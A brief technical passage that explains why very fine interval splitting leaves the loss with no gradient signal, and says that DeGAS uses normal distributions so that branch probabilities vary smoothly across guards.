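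More precise intervals can make training harder. If the method splits the inputs so finely that each box follows a single path, every branch has probability 0 or 1, and the loss can no longer be used to tell which way to move y. *DeGAS* instead uses normal distributions, whose branch probabilities vary smoothly across a guard.
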